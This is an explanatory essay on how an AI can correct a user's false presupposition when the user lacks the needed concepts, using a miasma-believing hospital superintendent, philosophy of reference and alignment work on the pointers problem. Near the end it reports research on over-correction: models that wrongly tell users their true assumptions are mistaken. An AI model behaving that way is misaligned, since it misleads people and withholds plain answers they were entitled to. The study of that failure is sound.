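# Explaining a broken presupposition to a user who lacks the AI's concepts

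## What it means for a request to rest on a concept that fails

A presupposition is something a question or request takes for granted and needs in order to make sense as asked. "When did the rain stop?" presupposes that it rained. If it did not rain, the question has a presupposition failure, which a short remark such as "It was dry all day" can usually correct. An AI system with a more accurate picture of the world than its user will sometimes encounter a failure that it cannot correct so briefly, because the true correction depends on concepts the user does not have.

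Suppose the superintendent of a nineteenth-century hospital has an AI. He believes that disease comes from miasma, a poison in air that has hung over filth and decay, and he has never heard of microbes. He asks the AI to clear the miasma from a ward where patients keep coming down with fever. Miasma does not exist. The AI can tell him so, but he lacks most of the concepts he would need to make sense of that.

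### Presupposition, common ground and accommodation

Philosophers usually start from the sentence "The king of France is bald", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that the sentence is false, because it claims in part that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson answered in 1950 that it is neither true nor false. Cohen (2008) explains that a speaker has to pick someone out before attributing anything to that person, so a speaker who fails to pick anyone out attributes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) turns this into a definition, on which one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false.

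Presuppositions are also easy to spot because they survive when the speaker denies the sentence, asks it as a question or puts it after an "if". "The miasma is thick today" presupposes that miasma exists, and so do "The miasma isn't thick today" and "Is the miasma thick today?" The same is true of the superintendent's request, since "Don't clear the miasma yet" presupposes miasma just as much as "Clear the miasma". Strawson's definition does not quite fit a request, because a request is neither true nor false to begin with. The nearest equivalent is that nobody can carry out the request or leave it undone. Since there is no miasma, an AI can't clear it by opening every window or leave it behind by doing nothing.

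In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) holds that we should study what speakers presuppose more than what sentences presuppose. A proposition is common ground in a conversation if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. A speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common ground. Acceptance here is weaker than belief, since people can treat a claim as true for the sake of argument or out of politeness.

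Common ground can come to include things nobody has asserted. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, remarked that it is surprisingly hard to say something unacceptable for lack of a presupposition. Roughly, his rule is that if someone says something that requires a presupposition not already in place, the presupposition comes into place at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits. He called this accommodation, and it works only if nobody objects. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he assumes Alice would know, so he adds this to the common ground and the conversation moves on.

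Accommodation is easy for the AI too. If it answers "I'll have the windows opened by morning" without objecting, the existence of the miasma becomes common ground between them. Stalnaker allows that going along with a falsehood can be sensible. When someone at a party says "the man drinking a martini is a philosopher", a listener who knows that the glass holds Perrier may let it pass, because the drink only serves to identify the man. This is reasonable when the false presupposition is irrelevant to the purposes of the conversation, but in the ward the choice of remedy depends on it.

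### What the superintendent believes and what the AI knows

The superintendent's theory is coherent. He thinks filth, drains and crowding give off bad air, which smells foul and makes patients ill when they breathe it, so the cure is to remove the source and get the air moving. The theory is also reasonable, since dirt and fever do occur together, and some of what he does about dirt will help with fever.

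The AI knows that this ward's fever comes from microbes, living things too small to see, which multiply inside a patient's body and spread to other patients mainly on caregivers' hands. The smell comes from decay. Getting rid of it would make the ward more pleasant but wouldn't remove the microbes.

The two share many words, such as "hands", "washing", "water", "smell" and "fever", and they could agree about everything in a washbasin that either could point to. They do not share "microbe", or "infection" in the sense of one organism growing inside another, although the superintendent may well use "infection" for a taint in the air. They can also misunderstand each other over words they seem to share, such as "clean", which to him may mean little more than having no smell.

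Here, an ontology is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or an AI uses to model the world. The superintendent's ontology includes miasma, while the AI's includes microbes, and miasma only as something people once believed in. So the AI can describe his theory to itself without much loss, but he lacks the concepts to describe the AI's.

### False belief, uncertainty and unawareness

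People can fail to know a thing in quite different ways, and only one of them makes the superintendent's case hard.

A listener might have a false belief. In Stalnaker's example, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Bob corrects her by saying "it's a girl", which is enough because Alice already knows what a girl is and was only wrong about this baby. Or a listener might be uncertain. If a superintendent wonders whether the drain under a ward is blocked, "it's blocked" answers the question. In both cases the listener already understands the possibilities and needs only one sentence to learn which is actual.

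Unawareness means lacking the concept, which is different from thinking something improbable. The superintendent has never considered that microbes on the nurses' hands might be spreading the fever, and he couldn't with the concepts he has.

Stalnaker's formal model, which represents a person's beliefs by the set of possible worlds compatible with them, helps show how deep the difference goes. It assumes that believers have full access to their own minds, so anyone who does not believe φ believes that she does not believe φ. Let φ be "microbes cause the fever" and write B for "the superintendent believes that". He does not believe φ (¬Bφ), so by the assumption he should believe that he does not believe it (B¬Bφ). But he does not, because that belief would also require the concept of a microbe. The assumption therefore rules out his actual condition, ¬Bφ together with ¬B¬Bφ. Stalnaker acknowledges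 that the model is an idealization, and it does no harm in the cases of babies and martinis. But it treats learning as ruling out possibilities the listener already has, and the superintendent needs a possibility he lacks.

Accommodation won't supply the missing concept either. Suppose the AI says "the microbes on your nurses' hands are causing the fever" and relies on Lewis's rule to add microbes to the common ground, as it added the sister. Bob could accommodate the sister because he knew what sisters are. Stalnaker points out that accommodation is impossible when a listener can tell that the speaker is presupposing something but can't tell what. In his example, a speaker gestures vaguely towards a group of women and calls one of them the senior senator from California. The superintendent is worse off than that listener, who can at least ask which woman the speaker means.

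"Living things too small to see" would be a good start to the correction, because it is made entirely of the superintendent's own words. But the phrase doesn't explain how a tiny creature gives a man a fever, why water that looks clear might carry it, or what soap has to do with any of this. Each answer takes another sentence, and the correction becomes a lesson. Unawareness rules out a one-sentence correction, but it doesn't mean he can never learn what the AI knows.

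### The three jobs of the reply

The AI's reply has to say that the concept fails, say why it fails, and say what the superintendent can do instead.

A doctor who believes in miasma can understand the statement that it doesn't exist, but the AI must word it carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two readings of denials like "The miasma is not causing the fever", one that keeps the presupposition and one that rejects it. On the first reading, the ward is full of miasma that happens to be harmless. If the AI says "There is no miasma in the ward", he may conclude that the air is wholesome and the patients are safe. "There is no such thing as miasma, and something else is making your patients ill" avoids both misunderstandings in words he knows.

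The advice is even easier. He already understands every part of "Everyone who touches a patient must wash their hands with soap before touching the next one," and he could give the order tonight.

Of the AI's three jobs, only the explanation needs the missing concept, but the other two depend on the explanation. Without it, he has only the AI's word that the theory he has worked by all his life is false, and he has a rule whose purpose he can't see. He may well enforce the rule on the nurses but excuse the surgeon because the surgeon's hands don't smell.

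### The pointers problem

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people actually want, and researchers there ran into the same difficulty by asking what "what people want" refers to. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) puts it in terms of a simple idealized agent standing in for a human. The agent has a world-model, a network of variables X joined by cause and effect, and a utility function u that scores how good a state of those variables is. It picks the action a with the highest expected utility according to its own model:

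E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

Most of the variables in X are latent, meaning the agent infers them and never observes them directly. The superintendent observes smells, flushed faces and deaths, and from these he infers miasma. He wants the miasma gone, and would feel cheated if the AI perfumed the room so that it only seemed gone. Wentworth insists that people care about the actual state of the things they value, not just their estimate of it. But "actually gone" gets its meaning from a variable in the superintendent's model, and that variable may correspond to nothing in the world.

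Wentworth therefore asks which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in this agent's model, and what "correspond" even means. He expects an answer for some concepts, such as "tree", because trees form a repeating pattern that any good predictor would pick up, but for others, such as "ghost", there is probably nothing to find. In that case, an AI that tries to help by working inside the superintendent's model will make bad predictions and keep airing the ward while the fever continues. If it works in its own model instead, it can't follow the instruction to "minimize miasma", because that model has no such variable.

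Wentworth gives several reasons why having the AI list its possible actions for the human to rank wouldn't avoid this problem. The human can't foresee all the effects, his model may be too inaccurate to foresee them correctly, and some actions may not fit into his model at all, as even the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted a premodern thinker's world-model. The last reason is unawareness, though Wentworth doesn't use the word. In the ward, it would lead a superintendent to rank a second window above a basin and soap, and he would be right to do so given what he believes.

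Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name of the problem, replied beneath the post that no general scheme for matching models should be imposed from outside. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and its user doesn't trust that belief, the user has good reason to distrust its plans, even if the AI has his values exactly right. Demski argued that people revise their ontologies all the time, and that an AI should learn how they would, on reflection, endorse handling such cases. This seems right but incomplete. Being correct about microbes does not by itself entitle the AI to act on them without the superintendent's agreement, but he would have to understand the issue before he could say how he wants the AI to handle it.

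### Three ways of answering

Jozdien's *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) opens with the puzzle of how to talk to such a person. An eighteenth-century altruist is deciding whether to eat meat and asks you whether animals have souls. You could explain that "soul" isn't really what they care about, then introduce moral patienthood (whether a being's interests count morally) and theories of welfare. Jozdien thinks this may work if they stay to listen, but wouldn't count on it. Or you could answer yes or no, based on what they were using "soul" to refer to. If they ask more, you can keep translating your real answers into their concepts, or at some point redirect their questions towards concepts that do refer to something real.

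In the ward, the AI could answer what the request was pointing at by saying "certainly" and putting in the basins. The fever would fall and the superintendent would get what he most wanted, but he would be surer of miasma than before. If the AI kept translating into his terms, it might tell him that "the miasma clings to the hands, and soap takes it off". That would work well until he asked whether a ward that no longer smells is safe to reopen. The AI could instead redirect him from the air to something he can check, such as which patients fell ill after which nurse had tended them. Redirection would require more patience from him than the first approach, but it is the only one of the three that would move him towards the truth.

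Jozdien does not choose among these replies or test them. The post uses the altruist as an analogy for a different worry, that an AI's own concept of its goal may be too blurry for anyone to aim the AI at it reliably. Still, two comments under the post bear on the superintendent. One reader complained that moral patienthood is about as confused an idea as the soul. This is a useful warning that redirecting someone to another concept is only as good as that concept, and microbes are a much safer choice than theories of moral status. Another reader argued that a language model trained on human writing would know all about an invalid concept and what people believe about it, just as it knows about vampires and unicorns. That is surely true of miasma, so the AI will have little trouble working out what the superintendent means, but this does not make it any easier for him to understand the AI.

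## Ways a concept can fail, and what remains of the request

A concept can fail in several ways, and each calls for a different reply. It is accurate to tell the superintendent that miasma doesn't exist, but it would be absurd to tell a nineteenth-century physicist that mass doesn't exist, even though the physicist's concept of mass also fails in a more accurate picture of the world. To work out those replies, it helps to set aside for now what the user can understand and imagine that the AI is answering someone who has both the old ontology and the new one.

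### When nothing answers to the concept

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought combustible things contained and released as they burned. Their critics, starting with Antoine Lavoisier, weighed what went into a fire and what came out. According to the summary of their argument in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, the weights show that a burning substance takes up oxygen and gives off nothing like phlogiston.

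Suppose a chemist of the time asks how much phlogiston a lump of charcoal will give off. "None" is a bad answer for the same reason that "There is no miasma in the ward" was, since it suggests that this charcoal happens to lack phlogiston. The accurate reply is that there is no such substance, and charcoal combines with oxygen when it burns, about 32 grams for every 12 grams of carbon.

The chemist's next request might need no correction. Joseph Priestley heated a compound of mercury and collected the gas it gave off. According to the lecture slides *Chemical Revolution*, candles flared up in it and mice stayed conscious longer than in common air. The gas was oxygen, but Priestley called it "dephlogisticated air" because it seemed to let burning things give off more phlogiston than common air did. Did "dephlogisticated air" refer to oxygen, or to nothing?

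Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to something on some occasions and to nothing on others. When Priestley used it to mean whatever is left after someone removes the phlogiston from air, he referred to nothing. When he used it for the gas that kept the mice alive in the jar, he referred to oxygen. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) sets out the general theory behind this. The right hypothesis about what a speaker refers to is the one that best explains why he said what he did, given his beliefs and surroundings. Scientists generally try to refer to what their colleagues refer to, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify. These aims can conflict, and a speaker may follow one in one sentence and another in the next.

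On this view an AI has to interpret each use of a word separately. It can carry out "Bring me another jar of dephlogisticated air" as asked, by bringing oxygen, but it has to correct the question "How much phlogiston did you take out of this jar?" But speakers don't keep the two uses apart. If Priestley had said that dephlogisticated air keeps a mouse alive because it has lost its phlogiston, the first half of his sentence would seem to be about oxygen and the second half about nothing, although he used the phrase "dephlogisticated air" only once.

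Whether "miasma" refers to nothing depends partly on one's theory of reference. Under a descriptive theory, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. Nothing fits the superintendent's description of miasma, so on this theory the word refers to nothing. Under a causal theory, a term refers to whatever stood in the right causal relation to people's use of it. If that relation is causing the fevers, "miasma" referred to microbes all along. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* describes the standing objection to each theory. Descriptive theories can't explain how a term keeps its referent when scientists change their theory, and critics say that causal theories make reference too easy and can't explain how a term ever fails to refer.

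Philosophers haven't settled whether a failed term can refer to something real, even for "phlogiston". Lewowicz (2009) argues that the word did refer, to "fire matter", which Lavoisier merely renamed caloric. This wouldn't help the AI much, because chemists have since given up caloric too. Ladyman, in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011), allows that some central terms of phlogiston theory referred, but concludes that reference isn't the main issue in judging what an old theory got right. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, holds that there may be no fact about whether a new theory shows that the things an old term named don't exist. His example is "belief". Some philosophers thought a new theory of the brain might show that there are no beliefs.

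The AI can avoid much of this by saying which of the superintendent's claims about miasma are true. Something in the ward does make patients ill, and it spreads from bed to bed, but it isn't a vapor and it doesn't smell. Someone with both ontologies would accept all of this whether or not they wanted to keep using the word "miasma".

### When the concept covers two things

Newtonian physicists used "mass" for a quantity with two properties. Momentum equals mass times velocity, and a body's mass is the same however fast the body is moving relative to whoever measures it. In special relativity no single quantity has both. Proper mass, m₀, is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity does not give the momentum. Relativistic mass,

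m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the body's speed and c the speed of light, does give the momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it grows with speed. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact of the matter about which of the two a Newtonian meant. The word partially referred to both.

A Newtonian's sentence about mass can still be true or false. Field's test reads "mass" as relativistic mass and then as proper mass. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither if the readings differ. "This sack has a mass of one kilogram", said of a sack on a scale, is true, because the two quantities are equal for a body at rest. "Mass grows with speed" is neither, since it is true of relativistic mass and false of proper mass. Two sentences that are neither true nor false can also form a false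 one when joined by "and". "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, and "Mass is the same for every observer" is true only of proper mass, so the combined sentence is false on both readings. This looks odd at first but seems right, because the Newtonian's mistake was to think that a single quantity made both sentences true.

Suppose a Newtonian asks for the mass of a one-kilogram body passing at 60% of the speed of light. The most accurate reply is that he has been treating two quantities as one, and that one is 1 kilogram and the other is 1.25 kilograms. If he asks about a loaded wagon moving at 30 meters a second, the AI can give him a single number, because the two quantities differ by about five parts in a million billion, too little for any of his scales to detect.

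The superintendent's concept of "clean" is like this. To him, a clean knife has no dirt that anyone can see or smell, and it also won't harm the patient. He never had a reason to separate these. A knife wiped until it shines is clean in the first sense but may not be in the second, so "Is this knife clean?" needs two answers. If the knife has been scrubbed and then boiled, it is clean in both senses, and the AI can just say yes.

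### When the question leaves out a parameter

The question "What is happening there now?" is complete in Newton's physics, where a single present moment extends through the whole of space. In special relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, roughly a standard of what counts as being at rest. The question is then incomplete because it doesn't specify a frame.

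For two people passing each other at an everyday speed v, the moments they should count as "now" at a place a distance L away, along their line of motion, differ by about

vL / c²

The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If one person sits on a bench and another walks past at 1.5 meters a second toward the galaxy, the walker's "now" in Andromeda is more than four days later than the sitter's. A fleet there could be at anchor "now" for one of them and moving "now" for the other, and both would be right.

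The accurate reply is that the question of what is happening in Andromeda now has no answer until someone picks a frame, followed by the answer for the frame of the person on the bench. It would be false to reply that nothing is happening there now, and misleading to say that "now" has two meanings, because there are as many standards for "now" as there are states of motion. An AI could also use the asker's own frame without mentioning it. This is harmless for places on Earth. If someone in London and a passenger flying overhead towards Sydney both ask what is happening in Sydney now, their present moments there differ by about fifty billionths of a second. Over larger distances, though, the AI would be making a choice that the asker doesn't know exists.

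The user loses less in the mass and simultaneity cases than in the phlogiston case. His old questions still have correct answers at ordinary speeds and distances, and someone who knows the new physics knows where those limits are. Miasma theory has no such range in which it is nearly right, so the superintendent's request needs a different repair.

### What a sentence still claims when its presupposition is false

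Yablo calls a presupposition failure non-catastrophic when the sentence still makes a claim that can be right or wrong. Strawson's view that a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false suggests that no such claim should remain, but *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* collects examples where one does. There were once two popes, one in Rome and one in Avignon. If both had slept in the same monastery bed, the inscription "The pope slept here" on its bedpost would seem true, even though "the pope" falsely presupposes that there is only one.

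Yablo's problem is how to work out what a sentence still claims when its presupposition is false. Ignoring every situation in which the presupposition is false doesn't work, because the actual world is one of those situations and the sentence would then make no claim about it. Yablo rejects a second method, which is to imagine that the presupposition is true and ask whether the sentence would be true as well. His counterexample is "The king of France is sitting in this chair", said of an empty chair that happens to be the lost French throne. If France had a king, he would be sitting in it, but the sentence still strikes people as false.

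Yablo's own method is to ask what more S requires of the world once π is granted. He compares this to finding the missing premise in an argument. In the case of the man with the Perrier, the argument runs:

- That man is the one drinking a martini. (π)
- *Missing premise*
- The man drinking a martini is a philosopher. (S)

The missing premise is "That man is a philosopher", which can be true whatever is in the glass. Yablo adds a condition to keep the premise independent of π. If the premise is false, the reason must be compatible with π being true, and if it is true, the reason must be compatible with π being false.

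The condition explains why some sentences about the king of France seem false and others seem to make no claim. "The king of France is sitting in this chair" implies that the chair has a French king in it. That is false because the chair is empty, which it could be even if France had a king, so the sentence counts as false. "The king of France is bald" implies that France has a bald king, but this is false only because France has no king, so Yablo's condition excludes it. That leaves "Any French kings are bald", and the denial of the original sentence leaves "Any French kings are not bald". Both are trivially true. When a sentence and its denial are both true in this way, Yablo says that the sentence makes no claim, and the failure is catastrophic.

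### What remains of "clear the miasma"

All of Yablo's worked examples are assertions. One can extend the method to a request by considering the statement that would be true if someone had carried the request out. Whatever that statement still requires without its false presupposition is the remainder of the request.

For the superintendent's request, the statement is "The miasma has gone from the ward", which presupposes that there was miasma in the ward. Without that presupposition, all that remains is "Any miasma that was in the ward has gone", which is trivially true, as is "Any miasma that was in the ward is still there". The ward is like the bald king and unlike the empty chair, because the sentence about the chair didn't presuppose that a king had ever sat in it. Taken literally, nothing remains of the request, and an AI that stopped here would conclude that nobody had asked it for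 anything.

The result improves if the AI includes more of what the superintendent takes for granted. He believes that the miasma in the ward is the cause of the fever:

- The cause of the fever is the miasma in the ward. (π)
- *Missing premise*
- The miasma has gone from the ward. (S)

The missing premise is now "The cause of the fever has gone from the ward", and clean hands could make it true. The false belief works here like a wrong name. Yablo takes from Strawson the example of someone who says that the United States Chamber of Deputies contains representatives of two major parties. No such chamber exists, but listeners know the speaker means the lower house of Congress, and what he said about it is right. In the same way, the AI can take "the miasma" to mean the cause of the fever and then drop the word. So "stop whatever is making them ill" is a remainder of the request.

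The request has another possible remainder, because the superintendent also believes that the miasma is what he smells when he walks in. With that belief as π, the missing premise is "What he smells has gone from the ward", and the remainder is "get rid of the smell". In his ontology the two requests are the same, so he has never had to say which one he was making. The readings that mention the fever also differ from one another. Sending all the healthy patients home would stop them from falling ill but leave the cause in the ward, whereas washing hands would deal with the cause.

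Yablo gives a smaller example of the same difficulty. A woman named Hilda thinks that *Principia Mathematica* had a single author and says that the author was born in France. The book had two authors, and neither was born in France. The missing premise could be that some author of the book was born in France, or that all of them were. Yablo prefers to take both together, though the choice hardly matters here because both are false. Doing the same in the ward would mean having the nurses wash their hands and also opening the windows. That is often sensible, because opening a window takes little effort and the superintendent would like the fresh air. But the two remainders can conflict. The disinfectant that best kills the microbes may itself stink, and then the AI has to know which remainder matters more.

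Logic alone may not decide what remains of a request once a false assumption is removed. In *Conversational Exculpature*, Hoek illustrates this kind of subtraction with the remark that Ellen wore the same type of hat as Sherlock Holmes. Subtracting the assumption that Holmes wears a deerstalker leaves the claim that Ellen wore a deerstalker. This example is easy because only one remainder is plausible. Hoek finds the idea of subtraction charming but complains that nobody has made clear how it works in general, and he thinks Yablo's later work hasn't fully clarified it.

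People's purpose is often a better guide. Yablo quotes Stalnaker on how much damage a false presupposition does to a debate or a command. Two people argue over whether to vote for Daniels or O'Leary, then learn that neither man is running. They have wasted their time if they wanted to decide how to vote, but they have lost very little if they wanted to compare the two men's characters.

To learn the superintendent's purpose, an AI can ask him, in words he already knows, whether he would rather have a foul-smelling ward where nobody catches the fever or a sweet-smelling one where patients still catch it. Any doctor would choose the first. "Stop whatever is making them ill" is therefore the best of the remainders because it fits what he wants, although the wording of his request would have allowed the others too. The AI would have to ask him separately whether he would accept closing the ward.

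### When the user's values depend on the concept

The superintendent can give up miasma entirely and still want his patients to recover, so the AI can still help him. Wentworth's example of a concept with no counterpart in the world was "ghost", and one reader who discussed his post couldn't see why it was a problem. If ghosts exist, the reader wanted them to be happy, and if they don't, there is nothing to do. A wish of that kind can stay exactly as it was, but it leaves the AI nothing to act on.

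Demski granted this and made the example harder. Suppose someone justifies almost everything she values by saying that it pleases her ancestors, and she relies on their still being around to be pleased. He listed several ways a real person might respond to learning that they aren't. She might give up every value she had justified through the ancestors and keep the few that remain. She might keep all her values without the justification. She might keep the justification in a more abstract form, in which "pleasing the ancestors" no longer requires the ancestors to exist. Or she might keep most of her values and revise the ones that ancestor worship had distorted.

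These four responses lead to different advice. Suppose she asks an AI whether selling the family's land to pay for her daughter's schooling would please her grandparents. Under the first response, whatever reason she had to keep the land is gone, so she should probably sell. Under the second, she still values keeping the land for its own sake. Under the third, the question becomes what her grandparents would have wanted, and they may have cared more about the girl than the land. Under the fourth, she would first have to work out whether her attachment to the land was ever more than fear of the dead. The facts about ghosts don't determine which response the AI should use.

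Some people in these discussions thought the example contrived, since most of what anyone cares about doesn't depend on a single belief. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts will still protect her family. Her motives may also be more mixed than she says. She may light incense for the ghosts partly because her neighbors do, or because she likes incense. This is probably true of most people, and it makes the typical case easier than Demski's. But people do sometimes lose a belief that held much of their life together, as many do when they lose a religion.

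Demski thought the AI should let her choose among these responses after reflecting on them herself. Predicting her reaction wouldn't be enough. In the hardest version of the case, she wouldn't trust her first reaction, and would want time and perhaps help to work out what a wiser version of herself would think. Wentworth was more hopeful that there is some general way to match one model's concepts to another's, provided that the method can return no match instead of a wrong one. But he agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle cases with no match, such as the ancestors.

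### Rescuing a value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed a default for such cases in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article for Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the subject. The article begins with an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and whose scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The species could despair because there is "really" no heat, only particles, or it could conclude that heat had always been moving particles and go on valuing warm summers. Yudkowsky recommends the second response, on the principle that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X.

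This is hard to extend to a concept that refers to nothing. The obvious way is to move the value to the concept's nearest real counterpart, but there is no fact about which counterpart is nearest until someone says which features count. Suppose the species had believed that heat is a fluid called caloric, and had decided that the fluid was what it valued. Yudkowsky suggests that the closest real thing to caloric might be electricity, but nobody who loved warmth wants to end up loving electricity. Miasma has the same problem. Its nearest counterpart is the gas from rotting matter if smell counts, perhaps carbon monoxide if what counts is being an invisible poison that people breathe in, and microbes if what counts is causing these fevers.

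Arbital's article offers a partial answer, "rewinding". The species felt good about warmth before it had any theory of warmth, so it can discard the theory and attach the original feeling to moving particles. Similarly, someone who defined goodness as whatever God commands and then stops believing in God can go back to the feelings about right and wrong that she had before she adopted that definition. She needn't find the most godlike thing in the universe and obey it. Despairing, obeying the nearest substitute and rewinding are all logically consistent, and Yudkowsky argues only that a confused person will find rewinding the most appealing.

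Rewinding works well for the superintendent, since he surely wanted sick people to get better before he had heard of miasma. It is less clear how rewinding would help the woman with the ancestors, because if she grew up with them from infancy, she may have no earlier feelings to return to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything, and who can't rewind past that sense when they begin to doubt her. They might settle for a queen who knows a lot, or try to build one who knows as much as possible.

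Yudkowsky leaves open how many of the convictions that grew out of factual mistakes should be discarded. He points out that belief in souls that God had created equal helped turn people against slavery, so someone who discarded every such conviction might lose their opposition to slavery too. But he also thinks that most people's explicit moral theories are incoherent, evil, or both, which is a reason not to preserve them all.

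On Demski's view, the person should draw it and also say which features count. The superintendent can do much of this. He can say that he cares more that miasma makes people ill than that it smells, which is enough to rule out the gas from the drains. But he can't compare the candidates themselves, because one of them is a microbe and he has no concept of microbes.

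## Noticing a false presupposition and saying so

The superintendent's case is unusual. Most people who ask a question with a false presupposition have the concepts they need to understand the correction, so the AI only has to notice the mistake and say so. Even this is harder than it looks, because an AI can accept a false presupposition or object to a true one.

### Questions put to a database

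In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, from the late 1970s, Kaplan described CO-OP, a program that answered plain English questions from a database. He began with an imaginary conversation to show how other programs failed. A user asks which students got an F in a certain course in spring 1977, and the program answers "nil". The user then asks whether anyone failed and how many passed, and the program answers "no" and "zero". Only when he asks whether the course ran does he learn that it didn't. All the answers were correct, but the first three left him believing that the course had taken place, which Kaplan called stonewalling.

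Some of these questions don't, strictly speaking, presuppose anything false. If Sandy never took the prelims, "no" is still a true answer to "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" But someone who knew that Sandy hadn't taken them would already know the answer and wouldn't ask. Kaplan therefore used a broader notion, the presumption, which is a claim that follows from all, or all but one, of a question's direct answers. A plain "no" about Sandy misleads in the same way as "There is no miasma in the ward".

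CO-OP found presumptions by treating a question as a chain of sets. For "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" the sets are students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. The user presumes that each connected piece of the chain, such as "Linguistics courses" or "students that got Fs", exists. CO-OP first searched for the whole chain and reported any results. If there were none, it searched for the pieces separately and reported the smallest one that had no matches, for instance "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

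CO-OP built its corrections from the user's own words, so the user was sure to understand them. It looked for a false presumption only after a search had failed, so it didn't correct questions it could answer. For example, when a user asked for "the contact" at NASA headquarters and there were several, CO-OP listed them all without comment.

Each advantage came with a limitation. CO-OP could infer that there were no linguistics courses only if the database listed every course. It would have answered the superintendent with "I don't know of any miasma," because it took its words from the question and so could never introduce a concept the user hadn't used.

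CO-OP was developed at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *An overview of cooperative answering in databases* (1998), Aravind Joshi and Bonnie Webber started the field of cooperative answering there, and Kaplan and Eric Mays applied it to databases. Webber and Mays distinguished mistakes about what is the case from mistakes about what could be the case. Someone who asks which undergraduates are teaching algebra this term may be wrong only about this term, or may not know that undergraduates never teach. Answering "None" doesn't correct the second mistake, so that person may go on to ask which undergraduates are teaching geometry.

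Kathleen McCoy, also at Pennsylvania, worked on corrections that address the reason for a mistake. Someone who thinks a whale is a fish should hear that it is a mammal. They should also hear that the mistake is natural, because whales have fins and live in water, but that whales breathe air and nurse their young. This goes further than CO-OP because it explains the error as well as reporting it. The explanation works because the listener already knows about fins, breathing and nursing.

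### Extracting and checking presuppositions

A language model answers questions about everything but has no complete list of what exists. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes the usual modern approach. The system first lists the question's assumptions. For one of the paper's test questions, "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?", the list would include that Anne Frank was Goethe's mother. The system then checks each assumption by asking a language model, with or without giving it passages on the subject. Finally, it answers the question or corrects any assumption that failed the check.

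Researchers have built several benchmarks to test whether language models notice false presuppositions and say so. Two from 2023 use real questions, which (QA)² took from a search engine and CREPE took from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Syn-QA², from 2024, uses artificial pairs of questions, made by swapping one of the names in a true fact. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues first had three cancer specialists review language models' answers to real patients' questions. The answers were generally accurate, but the models often missed false presuppositions. The researchers then built the benchmark from questions that a language model wrote from common cancer myths and physicians verified.

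A system can do well on questions with false presuppositions just by objecting often, so Wang and colleagues also ran the existing methods on ordinary questions. They had the model simply answer the question, look for errors before answering, give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the question contained a false assumption, or follow the three steps. They also had an optimizer rewrite the instructions, fine-tuned a model on examples, and switched off some attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash and four open-weight models of around eight billion parameters, but didn't run every method on every model.

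Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers from 1 to 5. On a question with a false presupposition, an answer gets 1 for ignoring or reinforcing the mistake and 5 for clearly identifying it and explaining why it is wrong. On an ordinary question, an answer gets 1 for "correcting" something true and 5 for simply answering. On three of the benchmarks, Wang and colleagues compared Gemini's grades with grades given by three graduate students and found Gemini an acceptable substitute for a human grader. They left Cancer-Myth out of this comparison because grading it takes medical expertise.

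In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false presuppositions did worse on true ones. When Gemini answered the Cancer-Myth questions with no extra passages, it got a 5 on 29% of those with false presuppositions and on all the ordinary ones. When it had to give a verdict first, it got a 5 on 92% of the questions with false presuppositions but on 5% of the ordinary ones. It got a 1 on 94% of the ordinary questions, meaning that it wrongly told the user they were mistaken.

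The tradeoff isn't always this bad. On (QA)², when Gemini was given every available passage and simply answered, it got a 5 on 85% of the false-presupposition questions and 99% of the ordinary ones. With one of the three-step methods, it got a 5 on 92% and 96%, respectively.

### Why the checks fail

To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues gave the checkers correct lists of presuppositions, so the checkers only had to judge whether each one was true or false. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for some of the checkers.

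| Checker | Syn-QA², false items | Syn-QA², true items | Cancer-Myth, false items | Cancer-Myth, true items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no passages | 92.3 | 74.0 | 93.0 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 93.7 | 76.3 | 96.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 95.0 | 44.3 | 94.0 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all passages | 97.3 | 9.3 | 100.0 | 6.9 |

A checker that always answered "false" would score 100% on the false items and 0% on the true ones, and Qwen comes close to that. No checker reached 50% on the true items in Cancer-Myth, including a model trained for medicine. Letting Gemini reason before its verdict usually lowered its accuracy on true items, for example from 31% to about 21% on Cancer-Myth with web search.

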